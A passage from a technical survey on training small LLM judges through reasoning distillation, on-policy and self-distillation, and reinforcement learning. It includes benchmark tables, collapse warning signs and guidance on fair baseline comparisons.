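The Llama model did worse when prompted to reason than when it answered directly (68.8), and training on a few hundred traces fixed that. The Qwen model could already judge with reasoning, and it gained twice as much from reinforcement learning as from the traces. Huang and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning without the traces, so we can't tell from their results whether either model needed the traces.

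### Choosing a route

Whether to distil first depends mostly on the starting model, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces some of the time. Before paying for a teacher, a developer can have the model judge a few hundred labelled pairs several times each, in both answer orders, and read the traces. If the traces actually check the answers and accuracy is well above chance, reinforcement learning alone is a reasonable choice. If the traces are superficial or reasoning makes accuracy worse, as with the Llama model in Think-J, distillation should come first. Mixed verdicts on a pair do not by themselves show that the model can learn from it, because a judge that guesses also produces them.

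Starting with distillation is also better when the judge has to match one teacher's standard, or when its verdicts will be used as rewards to train a policy. Liu and colleagues' results favour it in both cases. It makes less sense when the teacher is barely better than the student, as in TIR-Judge, or when the teacher's licence prohibits training on its outputs.

For maths, code and other requests with checkable answers, reinforcement learning without a teacher has the strongest record. A developer who has the answers should reward the judge's own solution as well as its verdict. Rewarding both could also be useful after distillation. If the team can't run generation and training together, DPO on the judge's own good and bad traces is the simpler alternative.

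Distillation is probably the better choice for a project that has good traces and can afford only one stage. It takes much less computing time, and at 32B it brought RM-R1 within 2.4 points of its final RewardBench score. If the budget covers reinforcement learning, distilling on several hundred to a few thousand traces first costs little by comparison. Comparing the result with a run from the undistilled model on the same pairs will show whether the traces helped.

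## Distilling on the student's own judgments

A student trained on fixed traces has to continue its own text when it is used, including mistakes the teacher never made. Suppose a student judging the Schrödinger's cat pair writes "B names right concept" where the teacher wrote "B names wrong concept". The teacher's traces contain no example of what to write after this false remark. The student might correct itself, or it might go on praising B and choose it. More traces help only a little, because a good teacher rarely makes this mistake, so its traces rarely show how to recover from it.

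In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text instead of the teacher. The student writes a complete judgment, and the teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) runs a controlled comparison with training on teacher-written text, changing only which model writes the text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the main argument for the on-policy approach, which is that the student gets guidance on its own mistakes, including ones that might never appear in a fixed teacher answer. The survey also warns that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after a student's error.

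### The signal on each token

Training usually minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student's probabilities for the next token, $p$, and the teacher's, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. Computing it in full at every position is expensive. As Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, the most common version uses only the token $y_t$ that the student actually wrote:

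$$a_t = \log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t)$$

A positive $a_t$ makes the token more probable in future, and a negative one less probable. Here is the signal on three tokens from the mistaken judgment, using invented probabilities and assuming that the student's next word after the false remark is "But".

| Student's token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
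| right | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| But | 0.05 | 0.40 | +2.08 |

The student learns both to avoid the false word and to correct itself after writing it. A reward for the verdict alone would give all three tokens the same credit. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps only the sign of the signal, so these tokens would get +1, −1 and +1.

Forward KL swaps the roles of $p$ and $q$. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to start with "accuracy" or "clarity", while the student gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The reverse KL is 0.60 and the forward KL is 1.27. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a student less for settling on one of the teacher's options. This suits a small model that can't reproduce everything the teacher might write, but it could also narrow the range of criteria a judge uses.

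The teacher's signal does not depend on whether the student's verdict is right. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, warn that a teacher can give high probability to a plausible but wrong solution. They use a correctness check to decide when to trust the teacher, and this method improved on ordinary reverse-KL distillation by 2.9 points in tests with short outputs. Lin and colleagues keep only the positive signals when the final answer is correct and only the negative ones when it is wrong. Their method beat standard on-policy distillation on six reasoning benchmarks.

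Their rule would have a drawback for judges. If the student in the example recovers and correctly chooses A, the rule deletes the −3.00 on "right", the token that most needed correcting. Many more false remarks would go uncorrected because the student can guess the correct verdict by luck.

### Merging three specialists in RM-OPD

Training a judge by reinforcement learning on several domains at once can improve its performance in one domain but worsen it in another. In *RM-OPD*, a 7B judge trained only on maths pairs scored 96.4 on RewardBench's maths portion. Adding code and safety pairs to the training data raised its safety score from 68.9 to 82.2 but lowered its maths score to 92.6.

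RM-OPD trains the specialists separately and then combines them:

1. Three copies of a base model become teachers for maths, code and safety through reinforcement learning with GRPO.
2. A fresh copy of the base model, the student, writes eight judgments for each pair.
3. A router sends each judgment to the teacher for that pair's domain, which scores every token.
4. The student learns from these scores. The preference labels train only the teachers.

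The student wrote much longer judgments for maths than for code or safety, so maths supplied 63% of the training tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. RM-OPD reweights the domains so that each has equal influence. With those shares, a maths token would get a weight of about 0.53, a code token 1.52 and a safety token 2.26.

The teachers' prompts also include written criteria that the student never gets. Under the safety criteria, for example, harmless requests with alarming wording deserve a real answer. These criteria change the teachers' probabilities, so the student learns to judge as if its own prompt included them. One test request was for the best way of "destroying my opponent in chess". A judge trained by mixed-domain reinforcement learning preferred a refusal that recommended sportsmanship, while the RM-OPD judge chose the answer that gave chess advice.

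The experiments used 16 H800 GPUs and 74,086 preference pairs, split almost equally between the domains. The tests covered 16 subsets of eight benchmarks. These were the five described earlier, with RMB's pairs and lists counted as two, plus PKU-SafeRLHF for safety and Themis-CodeRewardBench for code. The table gives average accuracy over the 16 subsets, counting each teacher's score only in its own domain.

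| Judge | Built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.31 | 63.08 |
| Mixed-domain reinforcement learning | 71.45 | 72.72 |
| RM-OPD | 75.41 | 76.06 |
| Three specialist teachers | 77.41 | 75.11 |

RM-OPD scores 3.3 to 4.0 points higher on average than mixed-domain reinforcement learning, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 4.60 to 5.55%. The average gives every subset equal weight, though they range in size from 73 JudgeBench coding pairs to 8,866 Themis items. For the Qwen judge, just 19 more correct verdicts on the two JudgeBench subsets account for 1.4 of the 4.0 points.

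Among public 7B judges, RISE-Judge came closest to the Qwen version of RM-OPD, scoring 74.12, followed by CompassJudger-2 at 72.48. The better of the two RM-R1 judges scored 71.22, and JudgeLRM scored 67.43. The judges were trained on different data, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the training method.

Ablations on the DeepSeek version, averaged over 12 of the subsets, show where its gain came from:

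| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Mixed-domain reinforcement learning | 76.2 |
| RM-OPD without reweighting | 77.6 |
| RM-OPD without the teachers' criteria | 77.8 |
| Three specialist teachers | 79.1 |
| Full RM-OPD | 79.5 |

The criteria account for about half of the advantage over mixed-domain reinforcement learning, which used no such instructions. They also explain why the student could outscore its teachers, since the teachers were tested without the criteria in their prompts. When distilled without the criteria, the student scored below its teachers. The criteria lengthened the average judgment from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

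Removing the reweighting lowered scores by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and left maths almost unchanged. Most of the drop on code came from seven JudgeBench pairs.

The mixed-domain baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. When trained only on maths, it should have matched the maths teacher, but it averaged 83.9 on maths compared with the teacher's 86.9. The two runs must have differed, perhaps in how long they trained. RM-OPD also used more training overall, because it needs three teacher runs before the student's own.

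Outside the training domains, RM-OPD beat mixed-domain reinforcement learning on RM-Bench chat, 61.0 to 58.1, but lost on RMB's creative-writing pairs, 65.0 to 67.7.

RM-OPD shows that on-policy distillation can merge specialist teachers into one student. Because the teachers and the student share the same 7B base model, the results do not show that a small judge can learn this way from a much larger one.

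### Learning from a written rationale

A model can also be its own teacher if the teacher's prompt contains extra information. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu et al., 2026) uses HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset in which annotators explained each preference in a sentence or two. The student writes a judgment without the explanation in its prompt, as it will after training. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, then scores that judgment with the explanation in its prompt.

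The method targets requests where the hard part is deciding which criteria matter. In 102 sample judgments, words that named or defined criteria made up 17% of the tokens but 44% of the total reverse KL. The rationale therefore had an unusually large effect where the judge chose its criteria.

Hong and colleagues do not train on every position. They first measure how the rationale changes the model's uncertainty, using entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads out:

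$$\Delta H_t = H(\text{student at } t) - H(\text{teacher at } t)$$

If the student splits its probability evenly over four criteria, its entropy is 1.39. If the teacher puts 0.97 on one criterion and 0.01 on each of the others, its entropy is 0.17. The shift is the student's entropy minus the teacher's, or +1.22. Hong and colleagues call a large positive shift *sharpening*. In one example, a rationale containing the phrase "correctly includes" led the teacher to put 0.97 on "Correctness", while the student's probability was spread across the criteria.

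A large negative shift is called *spreading*. In a story-writing example, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83. The rationale stressed factually verifiable details, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

Hong and colleagues argue that sharpening teaches the student to memorise one expression, while spreading keeps several suitable criteria available. They therefore rank the positions in each judgment by $\Delta H_t$ and train only on the 30% with the lowest values.

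The next table compares this method with self-distillation on all positions and with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that rewards only correct verdicts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. The average is the mean of the two overall benchmark scores, and the last three columns show scores on parts of the benchmarks.

| Model and training | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | Average | RM-Bench chat | RewardBench 2 factuality | RewardBench 2 maths |
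|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Dr. GRPO | 81.9 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 62.7 | 86.3 |
| 4B, all positions | 83.7 | 71.7 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 68.4 | 85.8 |
| 4B, selected positions | 84.7 | 73.4 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 84.2 |
| 30B-A3B, Dr. GRPO | 85.8 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 87.4 |
| 30B-A3B, all positions | 85.5 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 81.4 |
| 30B-A3B, selected positions | 87.8 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 84.2 |

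Position-selective training beat Dr. GRPO by 2.9 points at 4B and 2.2 at 30B, with the largest gains on chat and factuality. Dr. GRPO did better on RewardBench 2 maths, but by only four to six of 183 prompts. The position-selective 4B judge also beat the 32B RM-R1 judge built on R1-Distill, whose average on the same tests was 76.9.

Dr. GRPO did not use the rationales, so this comparison combines the value of the extra information with the value of the method. The choice of positions is easier to isolate:

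| Positions used for training | 4B average | 30B-A3B average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| 30% with the lowest shift | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| 30% with the highest shift | 78.4 | 79.2 |
| Random 30% | 77.8 | 79.6 |

The direction clearly matters at 30B. At 4B, the recommended choice still scored highest, but training on the sharpening positions, which should have been harmful, came within 0.7 points of it and beat training on every position. The proposed explanation is therefore less convincing for small judges.

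The training method also affected how well a judge picked answers. For each creative-writing request, a model wrote eight answers and a 30B judge picked one through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the pick with a reference answer. Picks by the judge trained with Dr. GRPO won 55.6% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the judge trained by self-distillation on all positions and 63.2% for the one trained on selected positions.

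Replacing short human rationales with Claude Opus 4.8 rubrics nearly eight times as long lowered the 4B judge's average with selected positions from 79.0 to 77.7. Developers who already collect preference labels should therefore ask annotators for a sentence of explanation. Anyone using HelpSteer3-Preference should remove duplicates, because Hong and colleagues found that 918 of about 1,553 filtered validation examples also appeared in the training set.

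*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) adds self-distillation to reinforcement learning. Its judge, STEP-GRM, first learns from a large model's fixed traces. It then writes its own judgments, and a copy of the judge with a reference rubric in its prompt scores them. Removing this self-distillation lowered the 4B judge's average on RewardBench and RM-Bench from 79.7 to 78.9. The score for how well the judge's criteria matched those in human feedback fell further, from 35.3 to 28.8.

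Giving the teacher extra information does not always make its guidance useful. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested self-distillation with worked solutions on competition maths. In one run with reasoning off, accuracy fell from 18.4% to 14.7% after 20 training steps and recovered only to 17.5% after 60. With reasoning on, the same 60-step model scored 64.8%, up from 62.5% before training. A developer should test several checkpoints in the mode the judge will use.

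### Requirements and cost

The teacher has to assign a probability to the exact tokens the student wrote, so the standard method requires a shared vocabulary. A Qwen student and a Llama teacher may split the same word into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be matched directly. *SimpleOPD* (2026) adapts the method to work across tokenizers, but this adds another component that can fail.

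The developer also needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which rules out closed models that return only text. RM-OPD needs just one probability per token, while Hong and colleagues use the probabilities of the teacher's 100 most likely tokens and group the rest together. Self-distillation meets both requirements because the teacher and student are versions of the same model.

The teacher has to run throughout training. Scoring finished text is faster than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel, but the volume is large. RM-OPD uses 128 pairs and eight judgments per pair at each step. At about 4,400 tokens per judgment, the student would write and the teachers would score 4.5 million tokens per step, or 4.5 billion over the maximum of 1,000 steps. Three 7B teachers also need roughly 45 GB of memory for their parameters alone. The teacher only has to write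 fixed traces once, and a developer can reuse them for several students with different vocabularies.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes ways to save compute, such as storing the teacher's computations and reusing text the student generated earlier. Reused text becomes less representative of the student's output as the student changes, so reusing it loses part of the benefit of on-policy training.

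### Collapse and its warning signs

On-policy distillation can fail badly even when its training curves look normal. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems. The loss converged smoothly, and accuracy on competition problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. By the end, though, 99.4% of the student's outputs hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's.

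The teacher favoured bad text that it would rarely write itself. Before training, Cui and colleagues ranked the student's outputs by the teacher's average signal. The highest-ranked outputs were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. The teacher probably favoured them because repeated text is easy to predict, so even a good teacher gives the next repetition a high probability.

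A longer output can also dilute a penalty. Suppose a wrong 200-token judgment has an average signal of −0.5. If the student adds 1,800 repeated tokens on which the two models agree exactly, the average shrinks to −0.05 even though the reasoning is no better. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this incentive to keep writing and an opposite failure, in which the student gets stuck producing very short outputs.

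A mismatch in end tokens can cause the same runaway length. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) studied cases where the teacher and student use different tokens to end a response. The teacher gives the student's end token a low probability, so the student learns not to stop. Developers should check that the end tokens match before the first run, even when both models come from the same family.

A student's verdicts can also collapse to a single answer. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), which distilled knowledge of documents, one student answered "yes" to 105 of 106 questions. A pairwise judge that collapsed this way would choose A almost every time. If the answer order is random, the judge should choose A about half the time.

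At each checkpoint, a developer should measure accuracy, the share of A verdicts, average length, repetition and the share of judgments that reach the length limit. Neither rising length nor rising accuracy is enough to tell whether the model is collapsing. RM-OPD's judgments became more accurate as they grew longer, while one model in SimpleOPD's tests became modestly more accurate even as its repetition and truncation rates climbed.

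Several remedies have worked on maths problems. Cui and colleagues excluded outputs that hit the length limit from the loss, which raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. A student that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) limited how far the student could drift from a reference model and mixed in other training text, which improved results by 7.2% on average.

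Fine-tuning on fixed traces first may also teach the student things that on-policy distillation cannot. In two successful runs with different teachers, Cui and colleagues found no problem that the trained student could solve but the original could not, given up to 1,024 attempts. On-policy distillation may therefore, like reinforcement learning, strengthen only what a model can already do. If so, a judge that never notices a certain kind of error will first need examples from another source.

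Before starting an on-policy run, a developer can repeat Cui and colleagues' ranking on a few hundred of the fine-tuned student's judgments. If the judgments the teacher scores highest are correct and of normal length, the run is worth trying. If they are repetitive or often wrong, the developer should first change the teacher or improve the student's starting point.

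## Comparing the result with an instruction-tuned judge of the same size

Unlike the instruct model it started from, a reasoning-distilled judge has been trained on thousands of labelled pairs and writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Comparing the two models measures the combined effect of both changes. Labelled pairs cost much less without reasoning traces, so a developer needs to know how much of the improvement comes from the labels alone.

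### Three comparators that papers mix

A "non-reasoning baseline" can be a prompted instruct model, the same model fine-tuned only on verdicts, or a hybrid model such as Qwen3 with its thinking mode switched off.

The choice of baseline can triple the apparent benefit. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as a pairwise judge and counted a verdict as correct if it matched gpt-oss-120b's:

| Qwen3-8B judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
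|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.0 | 94.8 |

The distilled judge scores 15.0 points more than the prompted model with thinking off. Verdict-only fine-tuning accounts for 10.2 of those points, and reasoning adds the other 4.8. The verdict-only judge beats the prompted model with thinking on by 5 points, so learning the teacher's standard helped more than reasoning on this task.

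The 4.8-point difference still matters because the distilled judge makes about half as many errors as the verdict-only judge (5.2% of pairs, compared with 10.0%). Turning on thinking in the untrained model removed only about a quarter of its errors.

A distilled judge with its reasoning switched off is a poor baseline. It was trained to give verdicts only after a reasoning trace, so a low score without one may just reflect a lack of training in giving verdicts directly.

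### Setting up a fair comparison

Both judges should start from the same checkpoint, which rules out comparing RM-R1's instruct-based judges with its R1-Distill ones.

The two judges should also train on the same pairs. If the developer filters the traces by dropping every pair on which the teacher disagreed with the label, the distilled judge trains on a cleaner set, and the verdict-only judge should train on that set too. A second verdict-only run on all the pairs is also useful, because a developer who skips the traces would normally use every label available.

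In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same general-task prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, so only the form of the training text differed. A judge developer could do the same by collecting a direct verdict and a reasoned verdict from one teacher for each pair. Boizard and colleagues also compared students at equal compute, because reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary outputs. A judge that reasons therefore uses more compute than one of the same size that doesn't, and that compute could instead go to a larger model without reasoning.

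Each judge needs its own training settings, chosen on the same validation pairs. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges needed more epochs than their verdict-only judges, so training both for the same number of epochs would have put one at a disadvantage. Each judge also needs its own prompt, tuned with equal effort, because a prompt that asks for a weighted rubric makes little sense for a judge that outputs one letter.

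The developer should test both judges on every pair in both answer orders. The developer can average a judge's results over the two orders or give credit only when the judge is right in both, but has to use the same rule for both judges. Missing verdicts should count as errors for both judges.

Finally, the developer should search the training data for requests that also appear in the test sets, including lightly edited copies. In RM-R1, Chen and colleagues flag the RewardBench scores of three Skywork judges for possible contamination. Using the same training data for both judges does not remove this problem, because one may memorise leaked labels more readily than the other.

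### Matched tests of distilled judges

The fine-tuned row of the Qwen3-8B table is the closest, though imperfect, published match at a small size. Only the reasoning judge had reinforcement learning, so the 4.8-point gap reflects the whole training recipe. The comparison also favours distillation because the traces and the labels come from the same model.

Liu and colleagues found that the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning judges in pointwise scoring shrank considerably once both were fine-tuned. The prompted 14B model with thinking off had an agreement of 41.7 with gpt-oss-120b. Verdict-only fine-tuning raised this to 87.8, between the 4B reasoning judge at 85.9 and the 8B reasoning judge at 89.3. On this measure, a larger verdict-only judge can do about as well as a smaller reasoning judge.

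In RM-R1, Chen and colleagues ran a matched test without reinforcement learning. They trained one judge on verdicts and another on reasoning traces, using the same set of about 9,000 examples. They also compared verdict-only fine-tuning on the full dataset with the complete RM-R1 recipe.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 examples, verdict only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
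| 9,000 examples, distilled | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Full data, verdict only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Full data, distilled then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

With 9,000 examples, the traces add 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. The mean of these gains is 2.3 points, slightly less than the 2.6 implied by the paper's averages. The untrained 32B model scored 85.8 on RewardBench, and distillation raised that by 3.2 points, 3.0 of which came from training on the verdicts alone.

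The traces made a large difference only on RMB. Verdict-only training on about eight times as many pairs raised the RewardBench score by 2.1 points but lowered the RMB score by 1.0. One explanation is that a verdict-only judge learns cues that work on pairs like its training data, while a judge trained on traces learns criteria that also apply to unfamiliar requests. Another is that RMB's labels come from GPT-4, and a student that copies one large model's criteria may agree more often with another large model.

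This ablation provides little evidence about small judges. The scores in its last row match those of the finished 32B instruct judge, so the other rows are probably 32B models too. Chen and colleagues report no equivalent test at 7B.

Fine-tuning on verdicts alone can also fail to improve a model. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used subjective human ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5 for how engaging a short story is. They had a reasoning model write several traces for each item and kept the first one whose rating matched the human rating. Fine-tuning a model on these traces brought it closer to human raters, while fine-tuning the same model on the ratings alone made it agree with them slightly less than before.

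That result could mean that a model learns too little about a subjective task from ratings alone, or that the ratings-only run needed different settings. A developer whose verdict-only judge scores below the untrained model should try a lower learning rate and fewer updates before attributing the whole gap to the reasoning traces.

Scalar reward models deserve a place in the comparison as well, because they also learn from labels without reasoning text. In RM-R1's tables, Skywork's 8B scalar model averages 77.5 over the three benchmarks and the 7B instruct-based RM-R1 judge averages 73.9. Their base models and training data differ, and Skywork's RewardBench score is one of those flagged for possible contamination. On RM-Bench they are level overall, at 70.1 and 70.2, but they get there differently:

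| RM-Bench comparisons | Skywork 8B scalar model | RM-R1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (style favours the right answer) | 89.0 | 79.2 |
| Hard (style favours the wrong answer) | 46.6 | 59.7 |

The scalar model gains more when the right answer also looks better and loses more when it doesn't. If a policy can earn reward through formatting, the hard score is more relevant.

### Switching thinking on and off in Qwen3

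*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta et al., 2025) compared Qwen3 with thinking on and off at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. Both modes received the same prompt and judged every RewardBench pair in both answer orders. The compute column is the number of arithmetic operations with thinking on divided by the number with it off. The averages weight RewardBench's four sections equally.

| Size | Average, off | Average, on | Chat Hard, off | Chat Hard, on | Reasoning, off | Reasoning, on | Compute |
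|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.9 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 51.5 | 70.3 | 2.2× |
| 1.7B | 67.6 | 77.9 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 1.8× |
| 4B | 79.1 | 89.7 | 60.1 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.1 | 1.8× |

Thinking adds about 10 points at every size. At 4B, nearly all of the gain comes from Chat Hard and Reasoning. Thinking adds about 19 points on each of these, compared with 3.5 on Safety and 1 on Chat. On a sample of a multilingual version of RewardBench covering 23 language varieties, thinking raised the 4B model's average from 75.6 to 84.4.

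The extra compute is modest because the judge has to read the request and both answers in either mode. But operation counts understate the extra waiting time because writing a token takes longer than reading one.

The study tests a thinking mode that the models already had, and none of them was trained on judging traces. It shows that small models can judge better when they reason first, but not how much a developer would gain by distilling judging traces into them. Liu and colleagues found that verdict-only fine-tuning gained more than switching thinking on, which is a reason for caution here.

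Jayarao and colleagues note that the 0.6B model does worse than chance on Chat Hard and Safety, even with thinking on. Missing verdicts probably explain this. With thinking on, the model gave no valid verdict on 7.0% of Chat Hard judgments and 4.3% of Safety judgments. If these counted as errors, about 50% of its valid verdicts were right in each section, the same as guessing. On Reasoning, 13.9% of verdicts were missing, and about 82% of the rest were right. Fixing the output format would therefore improve a 0.6B judge's maths and code scores, but wouldn't help it with subtle chat comparisons.

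The study also shows why prompts need tuning before a comparison. Jayarao and colleagues gave the models with thinking off several kinds of help:

| Qwen3-4B setting | Average accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, plain prompt | 79.1 | 1.0× |
| Thinking off, three runs combined | 80.0 | 3.0× |
| Thinking off, seven worked examples | 83.6 | 8.2× |
| Thinking off, written rubric | 84.0 | 1.3× |
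| Thinking off, reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 1.4× |
| Thinking on, plain prompt | 89.7 | 1.8× |

A rubric cuts the advantage of thinking almost in half. On Safety, the 4B model scores 95.3 with a rubric and 87.7 with thinking. The rubric also beats thinking at 1.7B but not at 0.6B, although the paper describes the pattern as consistent across sizes. Safety judgments follow a policy, and a rubric can state policy details that a model is unlikely to work out by itself, such as how to treat refusals of harmless requests.

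The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, an advantage that a deployed judge might lack. The main table also has no results for thinking combined with a rubric, so the gap between two well-prompted judges is unknown.

### Where reasoning models judge no better

Several studies find that reasoning helps little or does harm. Most test models that learned to reason about other problems, and the judging task is often not preference judging. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), which did study judges, found that reasoning helps on maths and code but adds little on factual recall.

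*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models' scores for translations and summaries correlate with human scores. The table compares the 8B Llama model distilled from R1 with the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Distilled from R1 | Ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, average of four criteria | 0.174 | 0.228 |
| Eval4NLP summaries | 0.368 | 0.488 |
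| English–German translation | 0.310 | 0.476 |
| Hebrew–English translation | 0.325 | 0.335 |
| Chinese–English translation | 0.410 | 0.421 |

The distilled model was ahead on only two of SummEval's four criteria, coherence and fluency. Larionov and colleagues conclude that distillation preserves evaluation ability down to 32B but not at 8B. They base this on a comparison with R1 itself, which mixes the effects of distillation and size. The distilled model's average on SummEval is lower than that of the ordinary model of the same size by 0.060 at 70B, 0.038 at 32B and 0.054 at 8B. The gap at 8B is smaller than the gap at 70B, so there is no sign of a special failure at 8B.

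These models learned to solve problems rather than to judge. Their weakness in scoring summaries is a reason to doubt that general reasoning ability alone produces good judgment, but it doesn't show whether training on traces written for judging would work.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models on a different task. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. Phi-4-mini-Instruct, an ordinary 3.8B model from Microsoft, scored 88.2% when limited to ten tokens and 87.6% when it could reason. Phi-4-mini-Reasoning, a version of the same size specialised for reasoning, scored 83.3%.

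The results for the 14B models were mixed. Phi-4 narrowly beat Phi-4-Reasoning on correctness, 89.6% to 88.2%. But when the judges scored conversations from MT-Bench, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores correlated at 0.57 with those of much larger models, and Phi-4's at 0.21. That test has only 80 conversations, but the gap is wide.

The reference answer probably explains much of the difference between SLMJury and the Qwen3 study. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only 0.25 points in SLMJury but by about 10 on RewardBench. A judge that already has the right answer to a maths problem can compare two numbers, while a preference judge usually has to work the answer out. In the Qwen3 study, adding a reference answer raised the 4B model's Reasoning score from 77.1 to 85.7 without thinking. Distilled reasoning is therefore likely to help less when the judge will always have a reference answer.

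At the smallest sizes, *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025) tested the 1.5B R1-Distill model on choosing between database queries. The paper reports up to 87% higher F1 than ordinary models, including much larger ones. However, all five ordinary models have the same F1 of 37.09, with or without a check that the queries run. A model would get this score if it gave every query the same label and 59% of the queries belonged to that class. The F1 gain therefore probably reflects where the ordinary models' scores fell relative to the cut-off, rather than R1-Distill being better at telling which query is right.

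Pairwise accuracy is the more useful measure because it has no cut-off. The distilled model got 51.3% of pairs right, compared with 49.4% for an ordinary 1.1B model and 50.9% for an ordinary 1.3B model. All three scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. As the selector in a complete system, the distilled model reached 56.0% accuracy on 400 questions and a 13B model reached 54.0%, a difference of eight questions.

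Reasoning also has a less obvious drawback, which appears in the probabilities behind a verdict. A pointwise judge assigns a probability to every possible score, and a program can take either the most likely score or the average. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 55% chance of a 6 and a 45% chance of a 7, and gives answer B an 80% chance of a 6 and a 20% chance of a 7. The two answers tie if the program takes the most likely score, which is 6 for both, but A wins by 6.45 to 6.20 if it takes the average.

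*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that written reasoning narrows this spread. Once the judge has written that an answer deserves a 6, it puts nearly all its probability on 6, and the slight preference disappears. With Llama-3.1-8B as a pointwise judge, writing a brief explanation before the score reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 0.101 to 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1.

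The table gives this model's RewardBench accuracy, with ties counted as half correct. In pairwise judging, the average is over the probabilities of the possible verdicts.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Most likely verdict | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, with explanation | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Pointwise, without explanation | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Pairwise, with explanation | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Pairwise, without explanation | 58.9 | 68.6 |

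Without an explanation, the pointwise judge gained 7.1 points from using the average. Almost all of this gain came from breaking ties, which had made up 35% of its verdicts. Across the four models tested, judges that scored answers using averages did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. But an explanation usually helped when small models chose directly between two answers.

These explanations were short and came from prompted models, so a judge trained on long traces may behave differently. Even so, a test that uses only the top score can understate an instruction-tuned pointwise judge's performance by several points, so the developer should use averages for both judges.

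### Is the gap larger than chance?

A different sample of similar pairs would have given each judge a slightly different RewardBench score. The standard error measures how much. RewardBench averages four sections of unequal size with equal weight, so the standard error of its average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

where $p_k$ is the accuracy on section $k$ and $n_k$ is its number of pairs. For the 32B instruct-based RM-R1 judge:

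| Section | Pairs | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 95.3 | 1.1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 83.1 | 1.8 |
| Safety | 740 | 91.9 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 95.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 2,985 | 91.4 | 0.6 |

Chat Hard contributes more than half of the variance because it is fairly small and its accuracy is furthest from 100%.

The difference in accuracy between two judges has a larger standard error than one judge's accuracy, about 0.8 points if their errors are unrelated. Near this accuracy, a gap has to exceed about 1.6 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. At lower accuracies, the threshold rises to almost 2 points.

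| RewardBench comparison | Gap | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|
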